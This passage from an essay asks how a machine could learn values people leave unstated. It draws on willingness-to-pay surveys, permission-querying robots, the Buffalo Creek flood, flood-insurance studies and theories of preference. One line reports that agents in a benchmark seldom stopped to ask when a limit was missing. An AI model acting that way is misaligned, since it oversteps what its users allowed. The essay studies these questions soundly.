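Someone who answers an imaginary question loses nothing by exaggerating. People are used to bargaining, where it helps to ask for more than a thing is worth to them when selling and to offer less when buying. In the German survey, 87% of respondents thought their supplier was unlikely to make such an offer, and these households asked for more and offered less than the others. This doesn't prove that disbelief made them exaggerate, since the two groups may have differed in other ways, as Frondel and colleagues acknowledge.

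Belief that the survey could influence the government mattered even more in a Canadian study. In *Revisiting the Gap Between the Willingness-to-Pay and Willingness-to-Accept*, Vossler, Bergeron and colleagues (2020) asked people about protecting wetlands in northern Quebec, where mining and hydroelectric projects threaten water quality and wildlife. Each person voted yes or no on a single proposal, knowing that everyone would have to pay, or would be compensated, if the government adopted it. Among people who thought the survey had at least a moderate chance of influencing the government, WTA was only 1.0 to 1.2 times WTP.

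Among people who thought the survey was unlikely to matter, the share who accepted compensation hardly changed over a wide range of amounts. If as many people accept a small sum as a large one, we can't tell from their answers what the wetlands are worth to them. A machine could use the same check by offering different people different amounts and distrusting their answers if the share who accept doesn't vary with the amount.

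Other evidence suggests that exaggeration doesn't account for the whole gap. The students in the mug markets traded real mugs for real money. Horowitz and McConnell found no significant difference in the ratio between experiments with real and imaginary payments. Tunçel and Hammitt concluded that weak survey methods don't fully explain the gap, although it was smaller in studies that gave people a reason to answer truthfully and when people had experience of valuing the good. People lack that experience for most background interests.

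People have more reason to answer a machine honestly than an economist's questionnaire, because the machine can act on the answer. When a household robot asks whether it may move a vase, the owner knows that it will do what they say. This reason weakens when a decision affects millions of people, because each of them may reasonably think that one answer won't change it.

People also do less harm by overstating how much they would mind losing something than by understating it. They can later correct a machine that is too careful, but one that isn't careful enough may destroy something nobody can restore. If people call every loss unacceptable, though, their answers don't help a machine that must choose between two losses.

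### Two amounts, two decisions

Suppose a machine that runs the German grid finds a way to save each household €5 a month by allowing one four-hour power cut a year. It should allow the cut if it relies on the average willingness to pay (WTP) of €2.10, but not if it relies on the average willingness to accept (WTA) of €7.47. Frondel and colleagues warn that a government that relies on WTA may spend too much on the grid if WTA is high only because people misunderstood the survey, while one that relies on WTP may do too little.

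With an average ratio of seven, Horowitz and McConnell estimate, for example, that roughly seven times as much land would stay undeveloped if the public owned the development rights as would if landowners owned them and the public had to buy them. Vossler and colleagues cite a search of one database that found 14 times as many studies of WTP as of WTA. They argue that using WTP where WTA is the right measure leads governments to provide too little of what people value.

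One reply is that which question to ask depends on who is entitled to the thing. The residents of a building are entitled to breathe, so a machine should ask what they would take to give up the air rather than what they would pay to keep it. This gives a clear answer for air but not for the lodger who hates the walking camera. If she has a right to privacy at home, the landlord has to offer her enough to accept the camera. If he has a right to keep it running, she has to pay him to switch it off, which she may not be able to afford.

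Income affects the answers even when everyone agrees about rights. In the German survey, richer households were less likely to accept any given compensation and more likely to pay to avoid the power cut. A machine that added up these amounts would therefore protect a rich district's electricity more than a poor one's, even if a power cut did the same harm in both. It could adjust for income, but someone would have to decide by how much.

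### Machines that choose what to ask

A machine can avoid using money by asking for permission. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) designed a robot that sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. It doesn't change a feature it is unsure about until the user gives permission.

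In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. The robot could also go through a closed door, after either moving one of two boxes or taking a longer route around them. It works out the best plan for each possible set of answers from the user, then lists the uncertain features that at least one of those plans would change, which are the carpet, the door and the two boxes. None of the plans would affect a third box or another door, so the robot doesn't ask about them.

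This helps with a weakness of Kano's questionnaire, which requires somebody to think of every feature in advance. A person couldn't list everything they would hate to lose, but a single plan changes far fewer things, and the robot can ask about those. The robot also has a reason to stop and ask, which the agents in *AM-Bench* seldom did when a limit was missing.

Users have limited patience, so the robot may ask about only a certain number of features, k. Let u(Q, C) be the value of the best plan the robot may follow after asking about the features in set Q, if the user is in fact happy for it to change the features in set C. The maximum regret of asking about Q is

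MR(Q) = max [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)],

where the maximum covers every other set Q′ of k features and every possible C. The robot chooses the Q with the smallest maximum regret.

Suppose the robot already has permission to use a route that takes 20 minutes. Crossing the carpet would take 5 minutes and going through the door would take 8, but the robot can ask about only one of them. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the user refuses the carpet but would have allowed the door. The robot then spends 20 minutes when it could have spent 8, a regret of 12 minutes. If it asks about the door, the worst case is a regret of 15 minutes, because the user might have allowed only the carpet, so the robot asks about the carpet.

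Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested the method on simulated floors with ten carpets. It found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when many features were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few of them.

Sometimes the robot doesn't have permission for any plan that would complete the task. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, looked for ways to find an acceptable plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Suppose that two plans both require opening a door, and that one also requires moving the left box and the other the right box. The chance that the user allows the change is 50% for the door and 60% for each box. Asking about the boxes first, because the user is more likely to say yes, takes 2.24 questions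 on average. Asking about the door first takes only 1.7, because a refusal rules out both plans. Similarly, if every plan for a job would pollute the air, a refusal to one question about air could rule them all out.

In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024), the robot chooses how to ask as well as what to ask about. It can ask the user to approve an action, correct it, compare it with another or demonstrate a safe one. The robot groups similar situations and asks about some from each group, asking more about groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It also considers how much effort each kind of answer takes and how likely the user is to give it. In four simulated settings, this method avoided damage such as broken vases as well as or better than other ways of choosing questions.

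A program played the user in most of these tests, and the method assumes that the user answers immediately and accurately. People may take longer, or be wrong about what an action would do. The robot also starts by assuming that all its actions are harmless, whereas the robot designed by Zhang, Durfee and Singh assumes that an uncertain change is forbidden. If a robot runs out of questions before it asks about air quality, it may harm the air under the first assumption but not under the second.

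Unlike a price, a yes or no to a request for permission doesn't show how much of one thing a person would give up for another. Saisubramanian and colleagues point out that some tasks are impossible without a side effect, and that weighing the task against the side effect is hard when they are measured in different units, such as minutes and scratches. Willingness to accept (WTA) measures both in money, but brings back the problems of exaggeration and unequal incomes.

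### Losses that nobody thinks to ask about

These robots can ask only about features in their description of the world. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) assume that someone has already given the robot these features and that the user understands them. If air quality isn't one of the features, the robot won't ask about it, and treating every uncertain feature as forbidden won't protect air quality either.

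Asking people what they would refuse to lose may not reveal the values they leave unstated. Most people will probably mention their children, their home or their health, and few will think of the ventilation. The man with the Outcome Pump cared a great deal about how his mother left the building, but he didn't think to rule out an explosion until one had killed her.

When a machine asks permission to act, it has to describe what the action would do. If it asks, "May I switch the fans off between eleven and six?", someone thinking about the electricity bill will probably say yes. To get a useful answer, it must first work out that the bedrooms will become stuffy or dangerous, and then say so.

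A language model could suggest losses to ask about, since its training text describes many more dangers than the user would think of. For familiar interests, a promising approach is to draw possible losses from that text, use the plan to check which are relevant, and ask the user whether they would accept them.

Asking people what they would refuse to lose works less well for losses that no text describes. German households could say how much money they would accept for a four-hour power cut because economists had thought to describe one to them. In 1800, some people might have named a high price for giving up their anonymity in a crowd, but nobody had any reason to ask them.

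## The view that a value shows itself when it is threatened

An interest that nobody thinks to ask about can become obvious once something threatens it. Office workers who have never thought about the ventilation will notice if the fans stop on a hot afternoon, and one of them will complain. On this view, threats and losses are a learner's best evidence, because they make people notice what they had, find words for it and defend it. Like a question about an imagined loss, a real threat supplies the variation that everyday choices lack. Garfinkel's students created this kind of variation when they broke the rules of family life for up to an hour.

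### A valley that lost its neighbours

On 26 February 1972, a dam of coal waste collapsed above Buffalo Creek, a mining valley in West Virginia with 4,000 to 5,000 inhabitants. The psychiatrists Titchener and Kapp report in *Family and Character Change at Buffalo Creek* that the flood killed 125 people and took most survivors' homes, though it lasted no more than 15 minutes at any one point.

Most of the survivors stayed nearby. They worked in the same kind of mines, drove on the same roads and used the same shops, but they now lived in refugee camps among people they didn't know. In *Loss of communality at Buffalo Creek*, the sociologist Kai Erikson (1976) argued that this separation injured them a second time. He distinguished individual trauma, a blow to one person's mind, from collective trauma, which damages the bonds between people. People can suffer one without the other, such as individual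 trauma after a car crash or collective trauma after a slum clearance.

According to Erikson, the people of Buffalo Creek had never realised how much they relied on the community for their sense of security. Their friends were people they had been born among or lived next door to, and many didn't know how to make new ones. Married couples found it hard to talk or make decisions without the routines of the neighbourhood. A woman who had moved to the middle of a large town nearby said, "It is like being all alone in the middle of a desert."

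A learner watching the valley before the flood would have had little evidence of how much living near their neighbours mattered to people. Families stayed, but they might have stayed just for the work in the mines. They helped their neighbours, but they never had to choose between a house and a neighbourhood. A machine told to house thousands of people quickly could easily have done what happened in the camps, where people were given shelter but separated from their neighbours.

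The loss also led people to name what they had lost. In *From Chaos to Responsibility* (1976), the lawyer Gerald Stern describes how he and his colleagues sued the coal company on behalf of 625 survivors. The lawyers coined the term "psychic impairment" to cover both the survivors' psychiatric injuries and the loss of community that Erikson described. The court allowed claims even from residents who had been in other states on the day of the disaster. The company settled for $13.5 million, about $6 million of it for psychic impairment. The lawyers divided that $6 million using a points system that counted lost community ties.

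This evidence needs some caution because it comes from a lawsuit. Stern's firm brought Erikson in as an expert, and its clients had a reason to stress their suffering. Most survivors were not clients and had settled with the company. Titchener and Kapp considered whether the clients were exaggerating and concluded that most played their troubles down. The company's doctor disagreed and attributed the clients' troubles to earlier mental conditions. The flood also took lives, homes and neighbours at once, so the interviews can't show how much of the distress came from losing the neighbours.

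Buffalo Creek also shows that a threat may not reveal what people value until they believe in it. Rumours that the dam would fail had gone round for years, yet hundreds of residents said they didn't believe it had happened until moments after they saw and heard the water. Even if they had believed a warning, they would probably have thought of their lives and houses before thinking of their neighbours.

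### Losses that nobody can price

Tschakert, Ellis and colleagues (2019), in *One thousand ways to experience loss*, searched more than 100 published case studies of harm from climate change for losses of things that people value but can't put a number on, such as a sense of belonging, a shared identity or a way of making sense of the world. Carbon Brief's *Loss and damage* lists others from the same review, including dignity, traditions and the ability to move around. Tschakert and colleagues write that studies of loss often leave such things out because they are hard to measure.

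Accounts like these could give a learner a longer list of losses to look out for than most people would produce if asked. But the same threat caused reversible damage in some places and permanent loss in others, so a learner can't work out what people lost in a drought just by measuring the drought.

The record of such losses is also uneven. Tschakert and colleagues found that most accounts of lived harm come from rich countries, which doesn't mean people in poor countries lost less. A loss may make people notice and name what they had, but a learner gets that evidence only if somebody writes it down.

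### An interest that cost used to protect

New technology can threaten an interest without any disaster. In 1890, the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis argued in *The Right to Privacy* that recent inventions called for legal protection of what Judge Cooley had called the right "to be let alone". Newspapers had begun to sell gossip, and "instantaneous photographs" could capture people in private life. With earlier cameras, the subject had to keep still, so it was hard to photograph people against their will.

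Warren and Brandeis saw this as one more step in a long series. The law had first protected people only from physical violence, then also from threats of violence, and later from noise, smoke and damage to reputation. They also found signs of an interest in privacy in cases that had nothing to do with cameras. In *Prince Albert v. Strange*, an English court had forbidden the publication of etchings that Queen Victoria and her husband had made for their own pleasure, and even of a description of them. Warren and Brandeis reasoned that the court couldn't have been protecting the couple's profits, since they wanted no publication at all.

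Old texts can therefore hold clues to an interest before the main threat to it arrives, which gives some reason to hope that a language model could find them. But Warren and Brandeis wrote after the photographs had begun to circulate, and they knew what they were looking for. They also thought modern life had made people more sensitive to publicity. If so, the interest that cameras and newspapers revealed was partly new.

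A case from 2012 comes closer to the interest in not being followed everywhere. In *United States v. Jones*, the police had attached a satellite tracker to a suspect's car and followed its movements for four weeks. All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that this was a search under the Constitution. The majority relied on the police having physically attached something to the car, while Justice Samuel Alito's separate opinion relied on the length of the tracking. Before computers, he wrote, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical". Following a car for four weeks would have required a large team of officers and several vehicles, so the police rarely did it.

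Osborne's exercise with two limits has the same structure. Cost limited the police first, stopping them well before the point where people would have objected. Cheap trackers removed that limit, and the objection began to matter. Anyone who had studied police behaviour in 1980 would have seen that few people were followed for weeks, and could have explained this entirely by cost.

Alito thought that short-term tracking on public roads was consistent with people's expectations of privacy, but that long-term tracking in investigations of most offences was not. He didn't say exactly how long was too long, only that four weeks was. He also accepted that technology can change people's expectations, and that many people may give up some privacy for convenience. Court cases are also a selective record, because they show the interests of people who had a lawyer and a reason to fight.

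### What people do after a flood

Interviews and legal arguments show what people say about a loss. Economists have studied flood insurance in the United States to see whether a loss changes what people do, and for how long. Ordinary home insurance there excludes floods, so owners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy. In the years studied, the government set the price by national risk zones and didn't raise it for a home that had just flooded.

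Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared insurance records with floods serious enough for the president to declare a disaster. His main equation is

ln(policies per person) = Σ β(τ)·W(τ) + α + γ + ε,

where W(τ) is 1 if the community flooded τ years ago, α is a constant for each community, γ allows for whatever happened in the state that year, and ε is the remaining error. Each β(τ) is then roughly the percentage change in insurance compared with the year before the flood.

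The number of insurance policies in a community rose by 8% in the year of a flood, and the increase peaked at 9% the year after. It then shrank, and after nine years Gallagher couldn't distinguish it from zero. When a second flood hit the same community, the rise and fall repeated.

Insurance take-up also rose in communities that stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one. The increase was a third as large as in the flooded community and lasted six years. Gallagher found that local news carried three times as many flood stories when a disaster struck somewhere in its market. Within a market, the increase did not depend on how far a community was from the water or whether its flood history resembled that of the flooded place.

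These reactions say little about how much people value their homes. A simple formula shows why. For someone who is neutral about risk, the most they would pay for a protective measure is about

WTP = p · e · v,

where p is the chance of the loss as they see it, e is the share of the loss they think the measure would prevent, and v is what the threatened thing is worth to them. Suppose an owner expects a flood to do $100,000 of damage and insurance to cover all of it. If she puts the yearly chance at 0.5%, a policy is worth $500 to her, and she won't pay a premium of $700. After a flood, she puts the chance at 1%, so the policy is worth $1,000 and she buys it. Some years later her estimate slips back and she lets the policy lapse. Her house was worth the same to her throughout.

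Even if people treat a flood as evidence about risk, they react more strongly than the facts justify. Suppose a county has had eight large floods in 50 years, which is close to the typical rate in Gallagher's data. One more flood raises the yearly rate only from 16% to about 18%. But a resident who considers only the last ten years, which had one flood, sees the rate double from 10% to 20%, then drop again as the floods pass out of memory. In Gallagher's simulations, people who gave more weight to recent floods could produce the pattern he observed, but people who used the whole record wouldn't. The pattern would also fit people who judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example.

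Some of the apparent forgetting may be due to new people moving in. Insurance returned to its old level faster in communities with growing populations, though Gallagher found no significant difference between counties with high and low migration. Whether residents forget or newcomers replace them, a machine could keep the record that the community loses.

People reacted as strongly to floods that cost little as to floods that cost a lot. A learner that measured the loss by the size of the reaction would therefore conclude that both kinds did equal harm.

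### A lasting change and a compulsory one

Petkov and Ortega (2025), in *Learning from experience*, found a more durable effect in New York, which Hurricane Sandy flooded in October 2012. They looked separately at homes inside the official flood zone, where the government puts the chance of a flood at 1% or more a year, and homes just outside it. An earlier version of their study, *Flood Risk and Insurance Take-up in the Flood Zone and Its Periphery* (2024), estimates that, excluding apartment buildings, about 30% of buildings just outside the zone and within 250 metres of it flooded, about a third of the rate inside. Before the storm, there were about 78 flood insurance policies for every 100 houses in neighbourhoods mostly inside the zone and about 26 in those closest to it.

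Insurance rose sharply in both areas after Sandy. The increase was gone after three years inside the zone but lasted a decade or more outside it.

The kinds of policy people bought help explain the difference. Owners who accept federal disaster aid have to insure their homes for three years, and Petkov and Ortega attribute the brief rise inside the zone to this rule. Outside the zone, insurance was voluntary and fairly cheap. Many people there had probably assumed they were safe, and those whose homes flooded for the first time seem to have changed their minds and kept their insurance. Owners inside the zone may have already known the risk, or may have been unable to afford their more expensive policies once the rule no longer applied.

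A learner that saw only the number of policies might take the purchases inside the zone as a sign of new concern, even though the owners had to make them, and then take the cancellations as a sign that the concern had passed. The aid rule may also account for part of the rise and fall in Gallagher's national figures. It can't easily explain why insurance rose in places that stayed dry, where owners had no flood damage to claim aid for, so the television news probably had an effect.

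The lasting rise outside the zone is good evidence that people can learn something from a loss and remember it for a long time. They already knew they wanted a dry house, so they mainly learned that water could reach their street.

### Why people who lost more may offer less

In a survey after Winter Storm Uri, Texans who had gone longer without power were willing to pay less to prevent future blackouts, the opposite of what we would expect if loss reveals value. The storm left more than 10 million Texans without power in freezing weather in February 2021 and killed at least 151 people. *Watt's the Price of Keeping the Lights On?* (2026), a University of Houston study, reports on the survey, which questioned 1,500 Texans three months after the storm. Each person chose four times between two plans for the grid, which differed in cost, the length of future blackouts and the kind of reform.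 The researchers used these choices to estimate how much extra people would pay for each kilowatt-hour of electricity.

| Extra payment in cents per kilowatt-hour | No outage in the storm | Shorter than average | Longer than average |
|---|---|---|---|
| To avoid 12 hours of blackouts | 5.2 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| To protect the system against cold | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1 |
| To join a national grid | 1.9 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

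The average outage was about 46 hours. People whose outages lasted longer than that were willing to pay less than half as much to avoid blackouts as people who had never lost power. The differences between people with shorter outages and people with none were not statistically significant. The three groups were similar in income, politics and other characteristics, which suggests that the outages struck more or less at random.

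The researchers attribute the result to distrust. In their model, people expect to get only a fraction Γ of any improvement the authorities promise, and Γ falls for those whose experience was worse than average. Γ plays the same role as e in the formula above. Suppose a household would pay $200 to avoid a blackout, thinks there is a 10% chance of one each year, and believes a reform would prevent 80% of blackouts. The reform is worth $16 a year to them. After a terrible storm, they may put the chance at 20% but believe the reform would prevent only 30% of blackouts, which makes it worth $12. Even if they learned from the storm that avoiding a blackout was worth $250 to them, they would offer only $15.

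The survey somewhat supports this explanation. People with long outages were more likely to blame power companies and a lack of oversight, and 51.6% of them thought energy producers should pay for the reforms, compared with 45% of people with short outages. But people who blame a company for a blackout may still believe that a reform would prevent another.

The choices alone can't show whether people with long outages cared more about cost or distrusted the promised benefits. Relative to protection against cold, they gave cost about twice as much weight as people with no long outages did. But the model can recover only the ratios between weights, so doubling the weight on cost predicts the same choices as halving the weight on every promised benefit, which would fit distrust. Extra weight on cost would fit people who had less to spare after repairs, or who thought it wrong to charge them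 for a failure that wasn't their fault.

That last reason also fits a study from Sweden, where the storm Gudrun cut off power to many homes. In *The effect of power outages and cheap talk on willingness to pay*, Carlsson, Martinsson and Akay (2011) asked people before and after the storm how much they would pay to avoid outages. The average fell after the storm because more people answered that they would pay nothing. An earlier version, *Do Experience and Cheap Talk influence Willingness to Pay* (Martinsson and Carlsson, 2006), found no significant change among people who would pay something.

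Martinsson and Carlsson point out that the extra zeros fit the media coverage after the storm, which stressed a right to power without outages. Someone who thinks they have a right to something may refuse to pay for it because it matters to them. The share of zeros also changed when the researchers added a "cheap talk" script, a short text meant to discourage careless answers to hypothetical questions. So a learner shouldn't read a zero as proof that steady power is worth nothing to someone. For people who believe they have a right to reliable power, it would be more fitting to ask what they would accept in return for a less reliable supply.

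People may also offer little to avoid outages because they have grown used to them. In one of the earlier surveys reviewed in *Watt’s the Price of Keeping the Lights On?*, people who had been through outages of more than four hours would pay less to avoid another, perhaps because they had learned to cope. A family that has bought candles and a camping stove has less to lose in the next blackout. Other surveys in the review found that recent outages raised people's offers or made no difference. The effect of experience seems to depend on which of these influences is strongest in a given place.

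People may also respond to a loss in ways that a survey about public reforms doesn't measure. Mildenberger (2022) found that exposure to outages made people more likely to say they would buy a generator, but didn't change what they would pay for reforms meant to reduce wildfires or limit climate change. These people blamed their electricity company for the outages. Someone who wants steady power and no longer relies on the company to provide it has a good reason to buy a generator. A learner that looked only at people's support for public spending would miss that reason.

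To use such evidence, a machine would have to measure the other influences along with the reaction. It could ask people how likely they think another loss is and whether they believe the remedy would work. It could offer them several remedies from different providers, and check whether a law or a condition of aid required their choice. It could also repeat these measurements a few years later, after the news coverage has stopped. An ordinary survey could collect all this information, but the number of policies sold or the average offer doesn't include it.

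### When a loss teaches too late

Most of these researchers studied losses that had already happened. A machine can do the same without causing further harm, and Gallagher's unflooded communities show that people learn from their neighbours' misfortunes. A machine could learn better than those communities did by checking whether the flooded place has similar risks to the place where the machine is used. It can't learn this way about a danger it would be the first to create, because there is no earlier loss to study.

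When a danger is new, the machine could try out a change and see who objects. Suppose a city wants to save electricity by dimming its street lamps. It can dim them on one street for a week, tell the residents and give them a number to call. If they hate it after a few evenings, the city can turn the lamps back up the same night. The trial is acceptable because the loss is small, reversible and limited to one street.

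Each of those conditions can fail while the others hold. A ten-minute power cut is reversible and may affect only one building, but it isn't small for a resident who depends on a breathing machine. Cutting down one old tree is local but can't be undone. A setting that sends recordings from every household robot to its maker may do little harm in each home and be easy to switch off, yet it affects millions of people before any of them can complain.

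It is also harder than it looks to judge whether a change can be reversed. In principle, somebody could have moved the people of Buffalo Creek back beside their old neighbours. But by the time researchers described what was wrong, the survivors had spent a year or more apart, and some of their marriages had broken up. The settlement paid them between $7,500 and $10,000 each for psychic impairment, but it didn't restore the community. Tschakert and colleagues found that the same threat can do temporary damage in one place and permanent damage in another, which is a reason to try a change in more than one kind of place.

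Slow losses are a particular problem when a machine acts fast. Erikson described collective trauma as something people become aware of gradually, without the suddenness of an ordinary shock. Suppose a company puts recording robots into 10,000 homes a month, and people take six months to realise that they hate being watched. The robots will be in 60,000 homes before the first complaints arrive. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result about revising a machine's objective also requires the machine to work slowly enough for people to correct it in time.

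Waiting for complaints fails when the loss takes away people's ability to complain. Carbon monoxide has no smell, and people it poisons in their sleep may never know anything was wrong. Surveillance can have a similar effect on a larger scale. People who know that a machine records everything they say, and that its owner might punish them for objecting, have good reason to keep quiet. The lodger with the walking camera already complains only to a friend. If the camera also followed her to the friend's house, a learner might hear no complaint from her and take her silence for consent.

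## Whether the value exists before anything threatens it

Taking the lodger's silence for consent is a mistake only if she minded the camera all along. The methods described so far assume that a person gives every background interest, such as air, steady power or privacy, a definite weight, and that the learner merely lacks evidence of it. Many psychologists who study decisions doubt that such weights always exist. They argue that people often form a preference only when a question or a loss forces them to, and that the preference depends on how the question or loss arises. If so, office workers may not yet place any definite value on the ventilation for a learner to discover.

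### Preferences formed on the spot

In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) thinks that preferences about important, complex or unfamiliar things often don't exist until people are asked for them. He compares them to the calls of a baseball umpire who says of pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them," in contrast to one umpire who calls pitches as he sees them and another who calls them as they are.

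His main evidence is the *preference reversal*, in which people rank two things one way when they choose between them and the other way when they price them. He and Sarah Lichtenstein tested this in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other gave a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both bets are worth nine chips on average, and players chose each about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet asked a higher price for the riskier one.

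People who set a price seem to start from the prize and adjust it down too little, while people who choose pay more attention to the chance of winning. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding, with special incentives and controls for 13 possible flaws, but the reversals persisted. Other economists eventually eliminated them in markets where people repeated the task, got feedback and were penalized harshly for inconsistency, but nobody gets that kind of practice with losing breathable air.

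In another experiment that Slovic describes, people compared better air quality with a better computer. They tended to pick the air when they had to choose, but put a higher price on the computer, and 41% reversed their ranking in this way. Slovic argues that choosing makes people look for reasons, and the reasons for clean air sound nobler, whereas a computer brings prices to mind. A learner could average the two kinds of answer, but the result would depend on how many questions of each kind it had asked.

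Lichtenstein and Slovic, in a later book also called *The Construction of Preference*, suggest that people sometimes build preferences from whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. In that case, a survey helps create the value it measures. Slovic quotes advice that designers of environmental surveys should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects".

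The ratings that train chatbots may have the same problem. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some ratings are *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no opinion but give one because the task requires it. When they left out the least consistent raters, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't prove that those raters had no views, since they may differ from the rest in other ways. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that changing only the question could also shift the preferences people expressed, though the effect varied with the task.

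### Two prices that hardly agree

If each person had a single value for a thing, people who asked a lot to sell it should also offer a lot to buy it, even if everyone's selling price were higher than their buying price. Chapman, Dean and colleagues (2017), in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated*, checked this with 3,000 American adults and found almost no connection between the two prices.

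*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (2023) extended the work to 4,000 adults. Each person named a selling price and a buying price for lottery tickets, such as one with a 50% chance of paying about $10, and some of their answers counted for real money. On average, people asked 90% of a ticket's expected value to sell it and offered 68% to buy it. The correlation between selling price (willingness to accept, or WTA) and buying price (willingness to pay, or WTP) was about −0.1, so knowing one was almost no help in predicting the other. Among the 5% with the best scores on a short intelligence test, the correlation was 0.32.

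Careless answers can't explain why people give two unrelated prices. When Chapman and colleagues measured the same thing twice in one survey, the correlations ran from 0.64 to 0.83, and answers still agreed to some extent six months later. People this consistent aren't inventing a value afresh each time, but they don't have a single value either, or their two prices would be related.

One theory that fits both facts is that people have a range of values in mind and choose cautiously within it. Someone who thinks an object is worth between $2 and $5 to her won't sell it for less than $5 or pay more than $2 for it. If the top and bottom of the range vary independently from person to person, buying and selling prices won't correlate. On this account, the value does exist before anyone asks about it, but as a range rather than a single amount.

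The surveys also cast doubt on loss aversion as the cause of the endowment effect. Chapman and colleagues measured loss aversion in three ways, using gambles, and found that more loss-averse people didn't generally show a larger endowment effect. Of two German studies they cite, one that used a physical object found a clear link, and one with a representative sample found none.

Smitizsky, Liu and Gneezy (2020), in *The Endowment Effect*, tested loss aversion more directly by giving people an object and asking what they would pay to keep it. Suppose getting a mug is worth $3 to someone who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains. She should pay up to $3 to get a mug but up to $6 to keep one she owns. If she also feels the payment as a loss, both figures halve but the ratio stays the same. Smitizsky and colleagues found no evidence of loss aversion and concluded that people set prices strategically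 as buyers and sellers. People might also offer little to keep something because they resent paying for what is already theirs, as some Swedes may have after their power cuts.

Practice reduces the effect. List (2000), in *The Effect of Market Experience on the WTA/WTP Disparity*, let people at a sports memorabilia market swap one item for another. Newcomers made fewer swaps than standard theory can explain, but experienced traders showed no such reluctance. The traders may have discovered what the items were worth to them. Engelmann and Hollard (2010) suggest instead that newcomers are more unsure about trading than about the goods, and report an experiment that supports this explanation.

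In a brain-scanning study, *Trading experience modulates anterior insula to reduce the endowment effect*, Asai, Ertac and colleagues (2016) found that experienced traders had less activity than newcomers in one brain region when they sold things, and that this accounted for part of the difference in behaviour. They interpret this as a sign that experience weakens the negative reaction to selling. If they are right, a learner shouldn't assume that the experienced trader's price is the true one and the newcomer's is an error. Someone who had sold their privacy a hundred times might ask less for it simply because selling it no longer bothered them.

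### From lottery tickets to air

Chapman and colleagues had a good reason to use lottery tickets, which pay out in money. If they had compared how people feel about losing mugs with how they feel about losing money, a weak link might only have shown that the two feelings differ. But few people care about a particular lottery ticket, and the surveys mostly measure how people deal with risk. So finding that a person can have two stable, unrelated prices for a ticket doesn't show that they have no settled view about suffocating.

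Treating the value as a range shows when the difference matters. In the earlier example, option A saves one hour and keeps the air, and option C saves more hours but ruins it. Suppose a person's weight on air has no exact value but lies between 50 and 100. If C saves five hours, she should refuse it at any weight above 4, so the whole range gives the same answer. If C saves 80 hours, the answer changes at a weight of 79, which falls inside the range, so nothing about her settles whether she would accept. A learner that knew everything about her might still be unable to predict her choice without knowing how she would be asked.

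For breathable air, almost any offer a machine could make would fall below the range. For a robot that follows its owner around, the range may be wide and start near zero, because the owner might like the company on some days and hate it on others. Even a small convenience could then fall inside the range.

It is harder to say whether people valued community before anything threatened it. Before the flood, a family at Buffalo Creek might have given quite different answers about moving to a better house among strangers, depending on who asked and how. Yet Erikson found that people there had relied on their neighbours without realising it. That reliance could have been a fact about them even if they had no settled view of how much better a house would have to be to make up for losing those neighbours.

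### A disposition that nothing has triggered

The most widely held theory of desire suggests that a value can exist before anything prompts a person to act on it. On this theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways you believe will bring it about. *Desire* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) gives the example of Janet, who wants a yellow mango but isn't trying to get one. She might be asleep, or unwilling to go to the shop just then, but she would take a mango if it were easy enough.

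*Defending the motivational theory of desire* starts from the formula "To desire X is to be disposed to bring about X". By that test, an office worker wants breathable air all day, because she would open a window or leave if it ran out. This is a *standing desire*, one a person has even when it plays no part in their thoughts. A rival theory defines desire as a disposition to be pleased when something seems to be so and displeased when it seems not to be. This theory fits the lodger, who can't do much about the camera.

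The weakness of this reply is that almost anything can count as a disposition. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns that if we are too generous about what may trigger a disposition, we can always say that a person with a desire has one. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it, but soft wax takes the print of whichever seal presses it and has no print beforehand. If a clever campaign could persuade a town either to love or to hate dimmer street lamps, it would be odd to say that the townspeople had held both attitudes all along.

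To tell whether a threat revealed a value or created it, a learner can vary the trigger. Ghafouri and colleagues list signs of a genuine preference from survey research: the answer stays the same over time and across equivalent wordings, predicts what the person does, and fits their related attitudes. Almost anyone's objection to bad air would pass these tests. The lodger's dislike of the camera would probably pass too, since she complains about it to her friend unprompted. A householder's view on whether the robot may send anonymous statistics to its maker might well fail. Whether a value exists before the threat may therefore depend on the interest involved.

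Even a stable disposition may not reflect what matters to a person. In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) distinguishes two senses of wanting something: merely being disposed to get it, and being genuinely attracted to it. The New Yorkers who insured their homes as a condition of federal aid wanted insurance in the first sense, but perhaps not in the second. A learner that treated every reliable habit as a value would protect some things people would be glad to lose.

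### Interests that need no desire

A second reply is that air is good for people whether or not they want it. A newborn has no opinion about oxygen, and someone killed by carbon monoxide while asleep may never form one, but both are worse off without breathable air. If so, a learner doesn't need to find a desire for air before protecting it.

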